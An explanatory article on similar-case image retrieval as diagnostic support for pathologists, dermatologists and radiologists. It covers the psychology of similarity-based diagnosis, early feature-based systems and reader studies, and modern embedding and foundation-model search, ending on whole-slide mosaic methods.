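# Similar-case image retrieval as decision support for pathologists, dermatologists and radiologists

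## What does a similar-case search show an expert, and why might it help?

Similar-case image retrieval is a form of decision support for doctors who diagnose from images. The doctor submits an image, and a computer searches a collection of diagnosed cases and shows those that look most similar, each with its diagnosis. The technical name is content-based image retrieval (CBIR), because it searches by an image's content instead of by keywords. Researchers have built such tools for radiologists, pathologists and dermatologists.

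A radiologist is reading the chest CT of a man who has been short of breath for a year, and both lungs show scarring. Several diseases that scar the lungs can be hard to tell apart on CT. One candidate is usual interstitial pneumonia, a pattern in which the scarring is concentrated at the base and outer edge of the lungs and forms clusters of small cysts. Another is hypersensitivity pneumonitis, a reaction to something inhaled, such as mould or proteins from pet birds. In its late stage, it can look much the same on CT. The treatments differ, and a patient with hypersensitivity pneumonitis may have to give up pet birds if they are the cause.

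A radiologist draws a box around a badly scarred patch on a scan and starts the search. Her scan is the query image, the box marks the region of interest (the part she wants matched), and the archive is the stored collection of diagnosed cases. The search returns the three most similar scans, called the retrieved cases. This is a top-3 search, or in general a top-k search, where k is the number of cases shown. *Mind the gap*, a review of image retrieval in radiology (Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues, 2026), lists a system of this kind, which returned three chest CTs with their classification for usual interstitial pneumonia.

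Suppose a radiologist's search retrieves three cases, two of usual interstitial pneumonia and one of hypersensitivity pneumonitis. Majority vote, which takes the most common diagnosis among the top-k cases as the search's implied answer, gives usual interstitial pneumonia. She is free to ignore the count. When she compares the third case with her own scan, she notices dark patches of trapped air in both, which she had missed when she first read her scan. She therefore asks the referring physician whether the patient keeps birds. She could also have decided that the resemblance was superficial and kept her first impression.

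A retrieved case is only as useful as its reference diagnosis, the diagnosis accepted as correct for that case. Spada and colleagues want this diagnosis to rest on accepted evidence, such as tissue examination, microbiology or genetic testing, with documented follow-up of the patient. They warn that without this, even the closest visual match can mislead. In patients with scarred lungs, a biopsy is often too risky, so lung physicians, radiologists and pathologists frequently meet to agree on the reference diagnosis.

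### What the three specialists read

Radiologists read X-rays, CT and MRI scans, and a single modern examination can contain hundreds or thousands of images. Pathologists examine thin slices of tissue under a microscope or on a screen as a whole-slide image, which is a digital scan of the complete slide. These scans often have billions of pixels, so software processes them in small patches. Dermatologists examine the skin directly and in dermatoscopic photographs, taken through a lit magnifier that shows structures just below the surface.

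Pathologists, dermatologists and radiologists all spend much of their time on differential diagnosis. In *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019) define this as telling a disease apart from others that share its features, and give prostate cancer as an example. The Gleason grade expresses how severe the cancer is likely to be. A pathologist who suspects grade 3 also has to consider grade 4, which can look similar, and the choice may determine whether the patient has surgery or watchful waiting.

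*Hypothetical Abductive Reasoning in Dermatology and Dermatopathology* describes diagnosis as a loop. The doctor proposes one or more diagnoses that would explain what is visible, works out what else should then be present, and checks for it. A doctor who suspects psoriasis, for instance, should expect certain white blood cells in the outermost layer of the skin and can look for them at higher magnification. New findings can overturn an earlier conclusion, and a lesion first taken for an inflammatory disease may turn out to be a parasitic infection. Similar cases could help at two points in this loop, by suggesting a diagnosis the doctor had not thought of and by showing what a proposed diagnosis looks like when it is correct.

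### Precedents instead of an answer

Most diagnostic software for images uses a classifier, a model that outputs a diagnosis or the probabilities of several diagnoses. According to Santos, Ferreira Júnior and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer-aided diagnosis, and radiomics*, computer-aided diagnosis generally gives a single response, such as benign or malignant, while content-based image retrieval (CBIR) gives a set of cases similar to the unknown one.

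Showing similar cases instead of a predicted diagnosis matters most when the software is wrong. A radiologist who reads "hypersensitivity pneumonitis, 70%" has little to check the figure against except her own uncertain opinion. If she sees three similar scans instead, she can inspect them, and if they resemble hers only because the patients are of similar build, she may well notice and discard them. However, she still has to infer the diagnosis herself, and a doctor who cannot judge which resemblances matter gains less from seeing them. The two designs can also overlap, since a search that displays a majority vote above its retrieved cases is effectively a classifier that also shows examples.

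Doctors looked for similar past cases long before they had software for it. According to Cai and colleagues, pathologists who are unsure consult textbooks and online images, ask an expert for a second opinion, or order further tests. Radiologists do much the same, and some search the hospital's image archive by hand.

Each of these has a weakness. Young (2009) points out in *The Role Of Familiarity Of Context And Features* that textbooks tend to print typical examples of a disease. These are of limited use to someone puzzled by an untypical one. A colleague has to be available and to have seen a similar case. Websites need search terms. Santos and colleagues give the example of a doctor typing "pulmonary hamartoma" (a benign lung growth) into Google, but a doctor who can type that already suspects the right diagnosis or has fixed on a wrong one. The hospital archive ought to be the best source,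 since it holds real cases with their later course. However, its search function relies on the text of old radiology reports, which Spada and colleagues describe as often incomplete or inconsistent, with essential details of the image left out. Archives now hold millions of examinations, too many to browse. Radiologists therefore often decide without seeing a similar earlier case, even when their own hospital has one.

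### Diagnosis by resemblance

The argument so far assumes that seeing a similar case helps. Psychological research supports that assumption, though nearly all of it is older than the current tools. Eva (2004), in *What every teacher needs to know about clinical reasoning*, sorts diagnostic thinking into two kinds. In analytic reasoning, the doctor lists the findings and weighs each against the candidate diseases. In non-analytic reasoning, the patient's resemblance to an earlier patient brings the earlier diagnosis to mind, often without the doctor knowing why.

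An early sign of how much the second kind contributes came from a study at McMaster University in Ontario. In *Improvement in Medical Expertise Independent of Stable Knowledge*, Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1988) showed 100 slides of 20 common skin conditions to six first-year residents in family medicine, six general practitioners and six dermatologists. Their error rates were 44%, 33% and 14.5%. After correction for the number of slides of each type, typical, textbook-like slides accounted for about 40% of the errors in every group. If the dermatologists' advantage lay in better rules about signs and symptoms, these slides should have made up a smaller share of their errors than of the other groups' errors.

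In a second session at least four weeks later, general practitioners diagnosed 32 slides, half of which they had seen before. They misdiagnosed 31% of the repeated typical slides and 46% of the new ones. For atypical slides, the error rates were 48% and 60% respectively. This is a large effect for one earlier viewing, but the group was small, and the repeated slides were identical images, which are easier to recognise than similar ones.

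Brooks, Norman and Allen (1991) addressed the second weakness in *Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task*. In three experiments, residents and general practitioners diagnosed skin disorders after seeing earlier cases in the same setting. Some test cases looked like an earlier case, while others showed the same disease but looked different. The earlier cases helped more with the look-alikes. If they had merely brought the disease to mind, they should have helped equally with both kinds of test case.

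The doctors chose from a list that always included the correct diagnosis, so failing to recall the right name also cannot explain why they missed the dissimilar cases. The advantage for similar cases persisted when the test came two weeks after the first case. It also appeared both when doctors gave a quick first impression and when they argued for set alternatives before choosing.

Norman (2005), in *Research in clinical reasoning*, reviews later dermatology experiments in which similarity to an earlier case raised accuracy by about 40% for residents and by 28% to 44% for medical students. He cautions that the materials were highly visual and that the effect may not carry over to other kinds of diagnosis. This matters less for image retrieval, which serves specialties that work from images. A stronger reason for caution is that the evidence comes largely from one group. *Non-analytical models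 of clinical reasoning*, a review of this literature, reports that clinicians at every level from novice to subspecialist rely on similar past cases, but it draws mainly on its authors' own research programme at McMaster.

Doctors already recall similar cases from memory, but an archive could help because memory is patchy. Norman notes that a doctor may have last seen a rare condition long ago, or never. In the 1988 paper, the researchers suspected that whether an earlier case comes to mind depends on the setting in which the doctor met it and what the doctor did with it at the time. A search of stored images depends on neither. Spada and colleagues describe such an archive as an institution's visual memory, which is a fair comparison as long as one remembers that memory can also mislead a diagnosis.

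### When the resemblance is false

Hatala and colleagues (1999), in *Influence of a single example on subsequent electrocardiogram interpretation*, taught 41 medical students and 27 family medicine residents with electrocardiograms (traces of the heart's electrical activity), each accompanied by a short description of a patient. To mislead them, the test paired new traces with descriptions that resembled the earlier ones, although the correct diagnosis was now different. In an example Norman gives, half the residents had learned about a certain type of heart attack from a 55-year-old banker and half from an 80-year-old woman. All of them then saw a 55-year-old banker with a different heart problem.

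The residents' accuracy was 46% without a similar earlier description and 23% with one. The students did equally well in both conditions. A man's job has no bearing on how to read his electrocardiogram, and residents would be unlikely to defend using it, which suggests that they matched the cases without being aware of it.

Later attempts to produce the same kind of error have had mixed results. *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* reports that physicians who had encountered one case of a disease later gave that diagnosis wrongly to descriptions of look-alike diseases. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* reports no significant effect from an attempt to induce the same bias in 117 internal medicine residents. A misleading precedent can therefore do serious harm, but it does not do so reliably, and nobody seems able to predict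 when it will.

The first of these two experiments also tested a remedy. A week earlier, some of the physicians had compared diseases that resemble one another, concentrating on the differences. They made the misleading diagnosis about half as often as the others. Three retrieved cases that share a diagnosis may mislead an expert as the banker did. Cases that look alike but have different diagnoses prompt the kind of comparison that protected the physicians, and the pathologists interviewed by Cai and colleagues asked for such cases.

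Some evidence also supports using both kinds of reasoning together. Eva describes a study in which psychology undergraduates learned to read electrocardiograms. Those told both to trust a feeling of similarity and to check the features did better than those given either instruction alone. Norman reports a gain of about 10% in a dermatology experiment for students who started with pattern recognition and then checked systematically.

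In all of these experiments, the doctor was remembering the earlier case. A retrieved case is on the screen, where the doctor can examine it and reject it, and an image search doesn't consider whether the patient is a banker. It can still return irrelevant matches because of the semantic gap, the difference between what an algorithm measures as similar and what an expert means by similar. Some systems therefore include a refinement tool, which lets the user choose the features that count in the search.

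Case-based reasoning, a long-standing method in artificial intelligence, is built on the same idea. A program solves a new problem by finding a similar one that has already been solved, adapting its solution, and storing the result for future use. In a similar-case search, the software finds the earlier cases and the doctor works out how they apply to the new one.

### How researchers measure the benefit

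Researchers can test whether retrieved cases improve diagnosis with a reader study, in which clinicians diagnose a fixed set of cases with and without the tool. The researchers measure accuracy by comparing each answer with the reference diagnosis, and usually record time and confidence as well.

Many reader studies also ask whether the clinicians agree with one another. The usual measure for more than two readers is Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

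κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the proportion of pairs of readers who give the same diagnosis, averaged over the cases. If two of three readers say usual interstitial pneumonia and the third says hypersensitivity pneumonitis, one pair in three agrees. Pₑ is the agreement expected if the readers assigned diagnoses at random, using each diagnosis as often as the group did overall. With P at 0.7 and Pₑ at 0.5, kappa is 0.4. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means complete agreement. Kappa doesn't measure whether diagnoses are correct, so readers who all mistake the same melanomas for harmless moles still count as agreeing perfectly on those cases.

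An average gain in accuracy can likewise hide two opposite errors. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, as when a reader drops a correct diagnosis because the retrieved cases suggest a different one. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. A tool can reduce one and increase the other, so overall accuracy alone doesn't show which error the tool changed.

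## How did the first radiology systems find similar cases?

Between about 1995 and 2015, similar-case searches compared images by hand-designed features. These are measurements that programmers chose in advance, such as the average brightness of a region or the roundness of a nodule. Engineers and radiologists had to work out which measurements would describe what a radiologist sees, whereas today's neural networks learn what to measure from examples.

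QBIC, an early image search program for ordinary photographs, compared pictures by their overall colour and texture and by shapes that were easy to outline. Kak and Pavlopoulou (2000), in *Computer Vision Techniques for Content-Based Image Retrieval from Large Medical Databases*, explain why this approach fails on a lung CT. Emphysema, which destroys lung tissue, appears as dark patches with an unusual texture. The patches may fill only a small part of the image, so they barely affect measurements of the whole image.

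Kak's laboratory at Purdue University built ASSERT (Automatic Search and Selection Engine with Retrieval Tools), a system for searching lung CT images. A doctor first outlined the diseased region, because no software of the time could find such regions reliably, and the computer then looked for similar ones. According to Purdue University's *Content-Based Image Retrieval from large Medical Image Databases*, doctors can easily see where the diseased region is but find it hard to tell which lung disease it shows.

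### From an outline to a ranked list

Once the doctor had drawn the outline, ASSERT calculated 255 numbers. Some described brightness, such as the region's average grey level and how much it differed from the rest of the lung. Others described shape, such as length, width and orientation.

Brightness alone can't distinguish a fine speckle from one large dark patch. As Santos and colleagues point out, a count of the grey levels in an image contains no information about where they are. Texture features supply some of that information. ASSERT took them from a co-occurrence matrix, a table of how often a pixel of one grey level has a neighbour of another. One number that such a table yields is contrast:

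contrast = Σ (i − j)² p(i, j)

The grey levels of two neighbouring pixels are i and j, p(i, j) is the share of neighbouring pairs with those levels, and the sum runs over all combinations of i and j. In a smooth area, most neighbours are nearly the same grey, so contrast is close to zero. Contrast is higher in honeycombing, the clusters of small cysts found in badly scarred lungs, because bright cyst walls border dark air.

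Irrelevant measurements add noise to a comparison, so the Purdue team kept only a small subset of the 255. An algorithm built the subset one step at a time, each time adding the measurement that most improved the separation of the diseases.

The remaining step is to rank the archive. Endo, Aramaki and colleagues (2012), in *Content-based image-retrieval system in chest computed tomography for a solitary pulmonary nodule*, describe a simple way of doing this for lung nodules, which are spots that may or may not be cancer. The radiologist clicks on a nodule and the software traces its border, which further clicks can correct. The software then measures the nodule's size, roundness, internal brightness and margin. It standardises each measurement by subtracting the archive's average and dividing by the standard deviation. Without this step, a diameter in millimetres would count for far more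 than a roundness score between 0 and 1. Finally, it calculates the distance S between the query and each archive nodule:

S = √[(q₁ − r₁)² + … + (qₙ − rₙ)²]

The query's n standardised measurements are q₁ to qₙ, and the archive nodule's are r₁ to rₙ. Suppose the system used only size and roundness, and the query scored 1.0 and 0.5. An archive nodule that scored 0.7 and 0.1 would be at a distance of 0.5 from the query. Another that scored −0.2 and 1.0 would be at a distance of 1.3 and rank lower. Endo's system held 461 nodules and displayed the four nearest.

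The results depended heavily on the outline of the nodule. Endo's team compared the radiologist's outlines with those of two residents for the same nodules, using a score of 0 for no overlap and 1 for identical outlines. When the score was at least 0.85, the radiologist's search shared an average of 2.5 of its four retrieved cases with one resident's search and 2.1 with the other's. When the score was lower, the searches shared almost none.

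### What ASSERT found, and whether it helped

Kak and Pavlopoulou report that, in a test with 302 queries, 72% of the top four cases had the same diagnosis as the query when the software measured the outlined region, and 54% did when it measured the whole lung.

These figures are less impressive when compared with random selection. One disease, centrilobular emphysema, accounted for 168 of the 302 queries. If the archive had the same mix, randomly chosen cases would have matched those queries more than half the time. Whole-lung measurements matched them 53% of the time, so they were probably no better than chance for this disease.

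The team then tried to measure the signs that radiologists look for, which fall into four groups: lines and nets, nodules, areas that are too bright and areas that are too dark. For honeycombing, the software reduced the pattern to a thin skeleton, then counted the closed cells, measured their average size and counted how many touched the edge of the lung. Radiologists describe usual interstitial pneumonia in similar terms.

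For each sign, a statistical test picked the combination of measurements that best separated it from all the other signs. For small nodules, this meant trying all 15 combinations of four measurements. In an archive of 610 outlined regions from 314 images, the new features raised the share of retrieved cases with the correct diagnosis from 71.8% to 77.6%. Results got worse for three of the twelve diseases. Kak and Pavlopoulou blame the small number of examples for some of these.

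ASSERT eventually searched in two stages, first predicting the disease and then showing the most similar cases of that disease. The engineers separated the stages because the features that distinguish emphysema from other diseases aren't necessarily those that match one mild case of emphysema with another. However, this also meant that every retrieved case had the same diagnosis. If the prediction was wrong, all the cases supported the wrong diagnosis, and the doctor saw no similar case of another disease for comparison.

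Eleven physicians diagnosed a set of images with and without the system. Purdue University reports that their accuracy doubled with its help, a result published in *Radiology* in 2003. This doesn't show that looking at similar images caused the improvement, because a physician could have noticed that all the retrieved cases had the same diagnosis and copied it.

IRMA (Image Retrieval in Medical Applications), from Aachen in Germany, was one of two European projects with broader aims. It sorted images by imaging method, viewing direction and body region, so that a search with a hand X-ray wouldn't return chest images. In *Dicoogle, a Pacs Featuring Profiled Content Based Image Retrieval*, Valente, Costa and Silva (2013) single out IRMA because it worked with the Aachen university hospital's own image archive and radiology records, which most such projects did not attempt.

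medGIFT, from the University Hospitals of Geneva, adapted an open-source program for searching ordinary photographs. It treated visual features much as a text search engine treats words, giving more weight to those that are rare in the archive. Henning Müller, who led the project, told the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging that retrieval would probably serve mainly teaching and research, where irrelevant results do less harm. A teacher can even make use of cases that look alike but have different diagnoses.

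### Reader studies with nodules and breast masses

In most other early reader studies, readers judged whether a lesion was benign or malignant. They rated their suspicion on a scale, and researchers summarised the ratings as the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant lesion receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen benign one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

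Katsuragawa, Doi and colleagues ran an early study using scans from a lung cancer screening programme in Nagano, Japan (*Investigation of new psychophysical measures for evaluation of similar images*, 2003). Five radiologists assessed unknown nodules with and without seeing similar ones from a collection of 76 cancers and 413 benign nodules. The similar images significantly improved their performance.

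In *Classification of breast lesions with multimodality computer-aided diagnosis* (2006), Horsch, Giger and colleagues tested a workstation for mammograms and breast ultrasound that displayed similar lesions with known outcomes. In *Usefulness of presentation of similar images in the diagnosis of breast masses* (2012), Muramatsu, Schmidt and colleagues compared readers in the United States and Japan, using only mammograms. The table lists both groups' results alongside those of Endo's team, which counted correct diagnoses instead of calculating an AUC.

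| Study | Readers | Test lesions | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horsch and colleagues | 5 breast radiologists, 5 fellows | 97 breast lesions | AUC 0.87 | AUC 0.92 |
| Muramatsu and colleagues, US group | 10 radiologists, fellows and residents | 100 breast masses | AUC 0.915 | AUC 0.924 |
| Muramatsu and colleagues, Japanese group | 11 radiologists and breast surgeons | The same 100 masses | AUC 0.913 | AUC 0.925 |
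| Endo and colleagues | 1 radiologist, 2 residents | 30 lung nodules | 24, 20 and 23 correct | 28, 24 and 27 correct |

The gain in the Horsch study was four to six times as large as in the Muramatsu study, but similar images were only part of what its readers saw. The workstation also calculated a probability of malignancy and plotted the lesion on a graph of known benign and malignant ones (Ridley, 2006, *Multimodality breast CAD workstation improves diagnostic performance*), so the study can't show how much the similar images contributed. The workstation mainly helped readers recognise cancers. They correctly identified 93% of malignant lesions with it and 88% without it, while the change for benign lesions, from 66% to 69%, was not statistically significant.

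To isolate the effect of the images, Muramatsu's team had each reader rate a mass, view four similar benign masses on one side and four similar malignant ones on the other, and then rate the original mass again. Because the groups were equal in size, readers could not go by the more common diagnosis and had to judge which group the mass resembled more.

An earlier experiment by the same team had left the average AUC almost unchanged. The researchers concluded that similar images don't help with a cancer that looks benign or a benign mass that looks malignant, because the reader's first impression is probably wrong and the similar images reinforce it. For the 2012 study, they removed confusing cases from the archive and difficult ones from the test. Even then, the gain was about 0.01 and was statistically significant only in the US group (p = 0.047, against 0.13 in Japan). They acknowledge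 that the benefit could be much smaller among ordinary patients, but note that the high starting scores left little room for improvement.

Many individual ratings changed in both directions, which the averages don't show. On average, US readers moved their ratings clearly towards the correct answer for 13 masses and clearly away from it for 8, compared with 16 and 7 for readers in Japan. Most of the harmful changes in the US group were on benign masses, which readers found more suspicious after seeing the similar images. Muramatsu's team suggests that US radiologists, who face frequent lawsuits over missed breast cancers, may be especially reluctant to dismiss a mass once they have seen a similar cancer.

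That reaction is sometimes useful. In *Presentation of similar images* (Muramatsu, Schmidt and colleagues, 2009), similar images prompted residents to raise their low suspicion ratings for four cancers nearly to those of breast radiologists. *Retrieval of Reference Cases* (Muramatsu, Endo and colleagues, 2013) reports that when two X-ray views of a mass retrieved conflicting cases, readers tended to follow the more suspicious ones.

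Endo's study shows how an unbalanced archive can bias readers toward one diagnosis. All three readers gave more correct diagnoses with the system, but both residents got worse at recognising the seven benign nodules. One fell from seven correct to six, the other from six to four. The archive contained 396 cancers and only 65 benign nodules. When a resident searched with a benign nodule, on average only 1.1 of the four retrieved cases were benign, and Endo's team thinks this probably misled the residents.

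The same imbalance casts doubt on the improvement for cancers. When readers searched with a malignant nodule, an average of 3.4 to 3.7 of the four retrieved cases were malignant, but four nodules drawn at random from the archive would have included 3.4 malignant ones on average. Since 23 of the 30 test nodules were cancers, readers could also have raised their scores by diagnosing cancer more often. The study was very small, and the radiologist appears to have been Endo himself.

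### The semantic gap

A search could measure everything correctly and still return a poor match, because of the semantic gap between measured similarity and what an expert means by similar. In an example from Endo's team, the query was an irregular, spiky lung cancer. Three of the four retrieved nodules were cancers of the same type, but the one the system ranked second most similar was an inflammation.

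Adding more features didn't solve the problem, partly because a programmer can only measure a sign that somebody has described. Psychological research on diagnosis suggests that doctors often recognise a resemblance without knowing what it consists of, so some of what they see couldn't be turned into a formula.

A fixed set of features also can't suit every question. A radiologist may look at where the damage lies to tell two lung diseases apart, but care more about how much tissue has been destroyed when looking for a patient at the same stage of one disease. ASSERT's two-stage search was meant to address this, but the software had to predict the disease first.

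Cropping the image to a marked region also removed context that readers use. The Japanese readers in Muramatsu's 2012 study often complained that they couldn't see the whole breast, because they judge how dense a mass is by comparing it with the surrounding tissue and the other breast.

Some researchers tried to fit their measurements to expert opinion. Napel, Beaulieu and colleagues, in *Automated Retrieval of CT Images of Liver Lesions*, compared their search results with separate judgments of how similar the lesions looked, and found reasonable agreement for three types of lesion. Katsuragawa's team had ten radiologists rate the similarity of lung nodules, then trained a small neural network to predict the ratings. Its predictions agreed with the average of nine radiologists about as well as the tenth radiologist's ratings did. The network could learn how much weight to give each hand-designed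 feature, but it could not detect a sign that none of those features captured.

### Asking the user to mark the results

Another approach, relevance feedback, let the user correct the search. The user marked each retrieved image as relevant or irrelevant, and the software used the marks to search again. MARS, a general image search system, gave less weight to features that varied more among the images marked as relevant. If those images differ widely in brightness but have similar texture, brightness is probably not what the user is looking for.

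ASSERT used a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. As Kak and Pavlopoulou describe it, the first search returned the images nearest to the query. The doctor marked them as relevant or irrelevant, and the software counted the query itself as relevant. The software then built a tree that separated the relevant images from the irrelevant ones and applied it to the whole archive. It showed the images nearest to the query among those the tree classed as relevant, and the doctor could mark these too.

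This lets the meaning of "similar" change with the question, which a fixed formula can't do. However, after the first round of a top-4 search, the software has only five images to learn from: the query and the four results. With dozens of features, some will separate five images by chance. More rounds of marking supply more examples but take more of the doctor's time.

The method also depends on the doctor's ability to tell which results are relevant. A radiologist who suspects the wrong disease may mark the cases that fit her suspicion and reject the others, and the next search will return more cases like the ones she marked. However many cases she marks, the software can't respond to a sign that it doesn't measure.

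### Why the early systems did not spread

By 2015, researchers had shown that software could find cases with the right diagnosis more often than chance, at least for some diseases and when given a doctor's outline. The evidence that seeing these cases improved doctors' diagnoses was much weaker. The large gains came from studies in which readers also received a computer's prediction or searched an unbalanced archive. The experiment that best isolated the effect of similar images found a gain of about 0.01 in AUC, on cases chosen to be easy.

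Even a convincing tool would have been hard to install. Valente and colleagues explain that the standard hospital archives for exchanging images accepted only text queries, typically on items such as the patient's name and the type of scan. Most retrieval systems were research projects that searched their own image collections and had no connection to those archives, so a radiologist would have had to leave her usual software to use one.

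Each system also worked well only on the kind of image it was designed for. Tiny calcium deposits are a useful feature in mammograms but meaningless in most other images. The Purdue team had planned to add MRI scans of the liver, the knee and possibly the brain to its collection (Purdue University, 1999), but features designed for honeycombed lungs are of little use for a knee. Valente's team gave its archive software a general search that could compare images of any kind, but conceded that it produced worse results than a search using features designed for one kind.

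The work required of doctors was another obstacle. Endo's radiologist needed only one click to outline 19 of the 30 nodules, but ten or more for six of them. In ASSERT, physicians had to mark up the archived images in the same way as the query. Shyu's *A physician-in-the-loop content-based image retrieval system for medical image databases* describes how a physician outlined the diseased regions and marked anatomical landmarks each time an image entered the collection. That was feasible for a few hundred lung scans, but no hospital could have done it for the millions of images it already had.

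## How does a modern system search scans, skin images and whole slides?

In modern systems, a neural network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the software looks for archive images whose lists are close to the query's. The network can process an existing archive without a doctor outlining anything in the images.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Content Based Dermatoscopic Image Retrieval with Deep Classification Features* (Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple system of this kind for photographs of skin lesions. Its neural network processes each photograph in layers, and the later layers respond to visible structures, such as a brown network of lines or a cluster of blue clods. The team took the output of the last layer before the diagnosis, which is a list of 2,048 numbers per photograph. Together these numbers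 describe the lesion's appearance, although it is hard to say what any single one represents.

Most systems compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction:

cos(q, r) = (q₁r₁ + … + qₙrₙ) / (|q| |r|)

The query's embedding is q, the archive image's is r, and |q| is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A value of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction.

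Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the query's were (0.6, 0.8). The archive holds image A at (0.8, 0.6), image B at (0, 1) and image C at (1, 0). All four embeddings have a length of 1, so dividing by the lengths doesn't change the result. The similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.6 for C. A nearest-neighbour search ranks them in that order, so a top-2 search would show A and B. With 2,048 numbers the sum is longer, but the method is the same.

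The straight-line distance that Endo's team used for lung nodules would rank cases in the same order as cosine similarity here. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos(q, r), so a higher similarity always means a shorter distance. How the developers trained the network therefore matters much more than which formula they use.

A computer can compare a query with every image in a fairly large archive. *CheXtriev* (2026) describes such an exhaustive search for chest X-rays, and a way to show which parts of an image contributed to a match. The software covers one anatomical region of the retrieved X-ray at a time and recalculates the similarity. If the similarity drops sharply when the heart is covered, the heart contributed a lot to the match. This shows the radiologist where the two X-rays are alike, but not in what way.

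### How the network learns what is similar

Tschandl's team took a network already trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of everyday object and trained it further to diagnose skin lesions. This training tends to give images with the same diagnosis similar embeddings. Across three image collections, the average cosine similarity to a query was 0.667 for images with the same diagnosis and 0.601 for the rest. The difference is small, but a search shows only the few highest-ranked images.

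A search can also return diseases that the network was not trained to classify, because it can retrieve any case in the archive. A classifier built on the same network and trained on three diagnoses can only output one of those three. When Tschandl's team tried this with eight diagnoses, the search scored about twice as high as the classifier.

Training on diagnoses has a drawback, however. It rewards a network for placing two melanomas close together even if they look nothing alike to a doctor. Codella, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Human-AI (CHAI)*, call this mismatch the "user-gap" and tried to narrow it with metric learning, which trains a network directly on which images should be close. They showed it three images at a time: a and b, which are similar, and c, which is not. The network's error on such a triplet is the triplet loss:

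L = max[0, 1 + D(a, b) − ½(D(a, c) + D(b, c))]

D is the squared distance between two embeddings. If D is 0.5 between a and b, 1.0 between a and c, and 1.2 between b and c, the loss is 1 + 0.5 − 1.1 = 0.4, where 1.1 is the average of 1.0 and 1.2. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, which reaches zero once the average D from c to a and b is at least 1 greater than D between a and b.

In this study, a person without medical expertise sorted the skin images within each diagnosis into groups by visual similarity, including 20 groups of melanomas. Two images from the same group made a similar pair, and an image with another diagnosis served as the dissimilar one. The researchers left out pairs that shared a diagnosis but came from different groups, so the network never learned to treat two melanomas as dissimilar.

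When the network had trained on diagnoses alone, an average of 2.6 of the ten nearest images came from the query's own group. Adding the person's groups to the training raised this to 3.7. A network trained on photographs of faces, with no skin lesions, averaged 2.9, so training on diagnoses had made the search agree less with human judgement. Adding the similarity groups didn't harm diagnosis, as the AUC for recognising melanoma from ten neighbours rose from 0.757 to 0.774. However, the groups used for testing also came from a non-expert, and a dermatologist might sort the same images differently.

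People can sort a few thousand photographs by eye, but not millions of tissue patches. Self-supervised learning avoids this work because it needs no labels. In one common form, contrastive learning, the software makes two altered copies of a patch, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. The network learns to give the two copies similar embeddings and to give other patches different ones.

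Much of the tissue on a slide looks alike, so this method pushes apart many patches that belong together. *RetCCL* (2023) reduces the problem by first grouping similar patches and taking the groups into account in training. Its network was trained on about 15 million patches from more than 32,000 slides.

Networks of this kind are called foundation models when they have learned from very large collections and can serve many tasks. In *Pathology Foundation Models for Training-Free Case Retrieval in Salivary Gland Tumors*, Roesel, Kiermeyer and colleagues (2026) searched an archive with four of them. The largest, Atlas2, has about 2 billion adjustable parameters and learned from 5.5 million slides. The team did not train the models further for the search. This is attractive for rare tumours because a department may have only two or three cases of a type, far too few to train a classifier.

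### Searching a photograph or a scan

A dermatoscopic photograph usually shows one lesion, so one embedding is enough. A chest CT is harder to represent because it shows both lungs in hundreds of slices and may contain several patterns of disease.

One solution is to let the radiologist mark the relevant area, as ASSERT did. *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* describes systems that use the pattern or brightness inside a region of interest to search for similar CT scans. Marking a region focuses the search on what the radiologist is asking about, but it also removes the surrounding context, as it did in the early systems.

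Other systems analyse the whole lung. Fujifilm's *Deep-learning-based 3D content-based image retrieval system on chest HRCT* (2025) presents a prototype built on AI software for quantitative CT analysis. The prototype adds scans to the archive and finds similar ones fully automatically, without the manual work that held back the early systems. For obstructive lung disease, the system in *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval* compares scans by the extent and size of emphysema, the thickness of the airway walls and the small vessels in the outer lung. Its archive held 600 scans.

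Radiologists know these measurements by name, so they can question a match more easily than one based on 2,048 unlabeled numbers. But like the older features, the measurements miss whatever the software doesn't record. If it recorded only the total amount of scarring, for example, it would match a lung scarred at the base with one scarred at the top.

A foundation model for 3D scans avoids this choice, but it produces features for many positions in the scan, and developers must choose how to pool them into one list. *nnFoundation* (2026) tried the average, the maximum, the median and the standard deviation. An average suits disease that is spread throughout an organ, but a small tumour barely changes it. A maximum can preserve a small, strong signal, including a meaningless one. The published results use whichever combination of pooling method and field of view worked best for each network,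 so a hospital would have to find out which combination suits its own scans.

Some recent systems let the user specify what to compare. *NeuroCBIR* (2026) lets a user search brain MRI scans by the whole brain or by a single region. MedReCo, the system in *A Vision-language Framework for Comparative Reasoning in Radiology* (2026), takes an image and a chosen anatomical structure or disease, then ranks the archive accordingly. Its developers tested it on findings that are easy to confuse, such as an enlarged pulmonary artery and swollen lymph nodes beside it. Unlike relevance feedback, this approach doesn't require the doctor to mark any results first.

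### A mosaic of patches

Whole slides are hard to search at scale because each has many patches, and every patch has its own embedding. Comparing all the patches in two slides of 10,000 patches each takes 100 million comparisons, and an archive may hold hundreds of thousands of slides. Slide search systems differ mainly in how they avoid these comparisons and what information they discard to do so.

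Yottixel, developed by University of Waterloo researchers and the company Huron Digital Pathology, keeps a small selection of patches from each slide, called a mosaic. The software first sorts the slide's patches into nine groups by colour (Kalra, Choi and colleagues, 2019). The developers chose nine after looking at many slides and finding no more than nine visibly different kinds of region. Because pathologists stain tissue before scanning it, colour often separates muscle from fat or blood, and sometimes cancer from everything else. The software then selects about 5% of the patches in each group, spread out across the slide.

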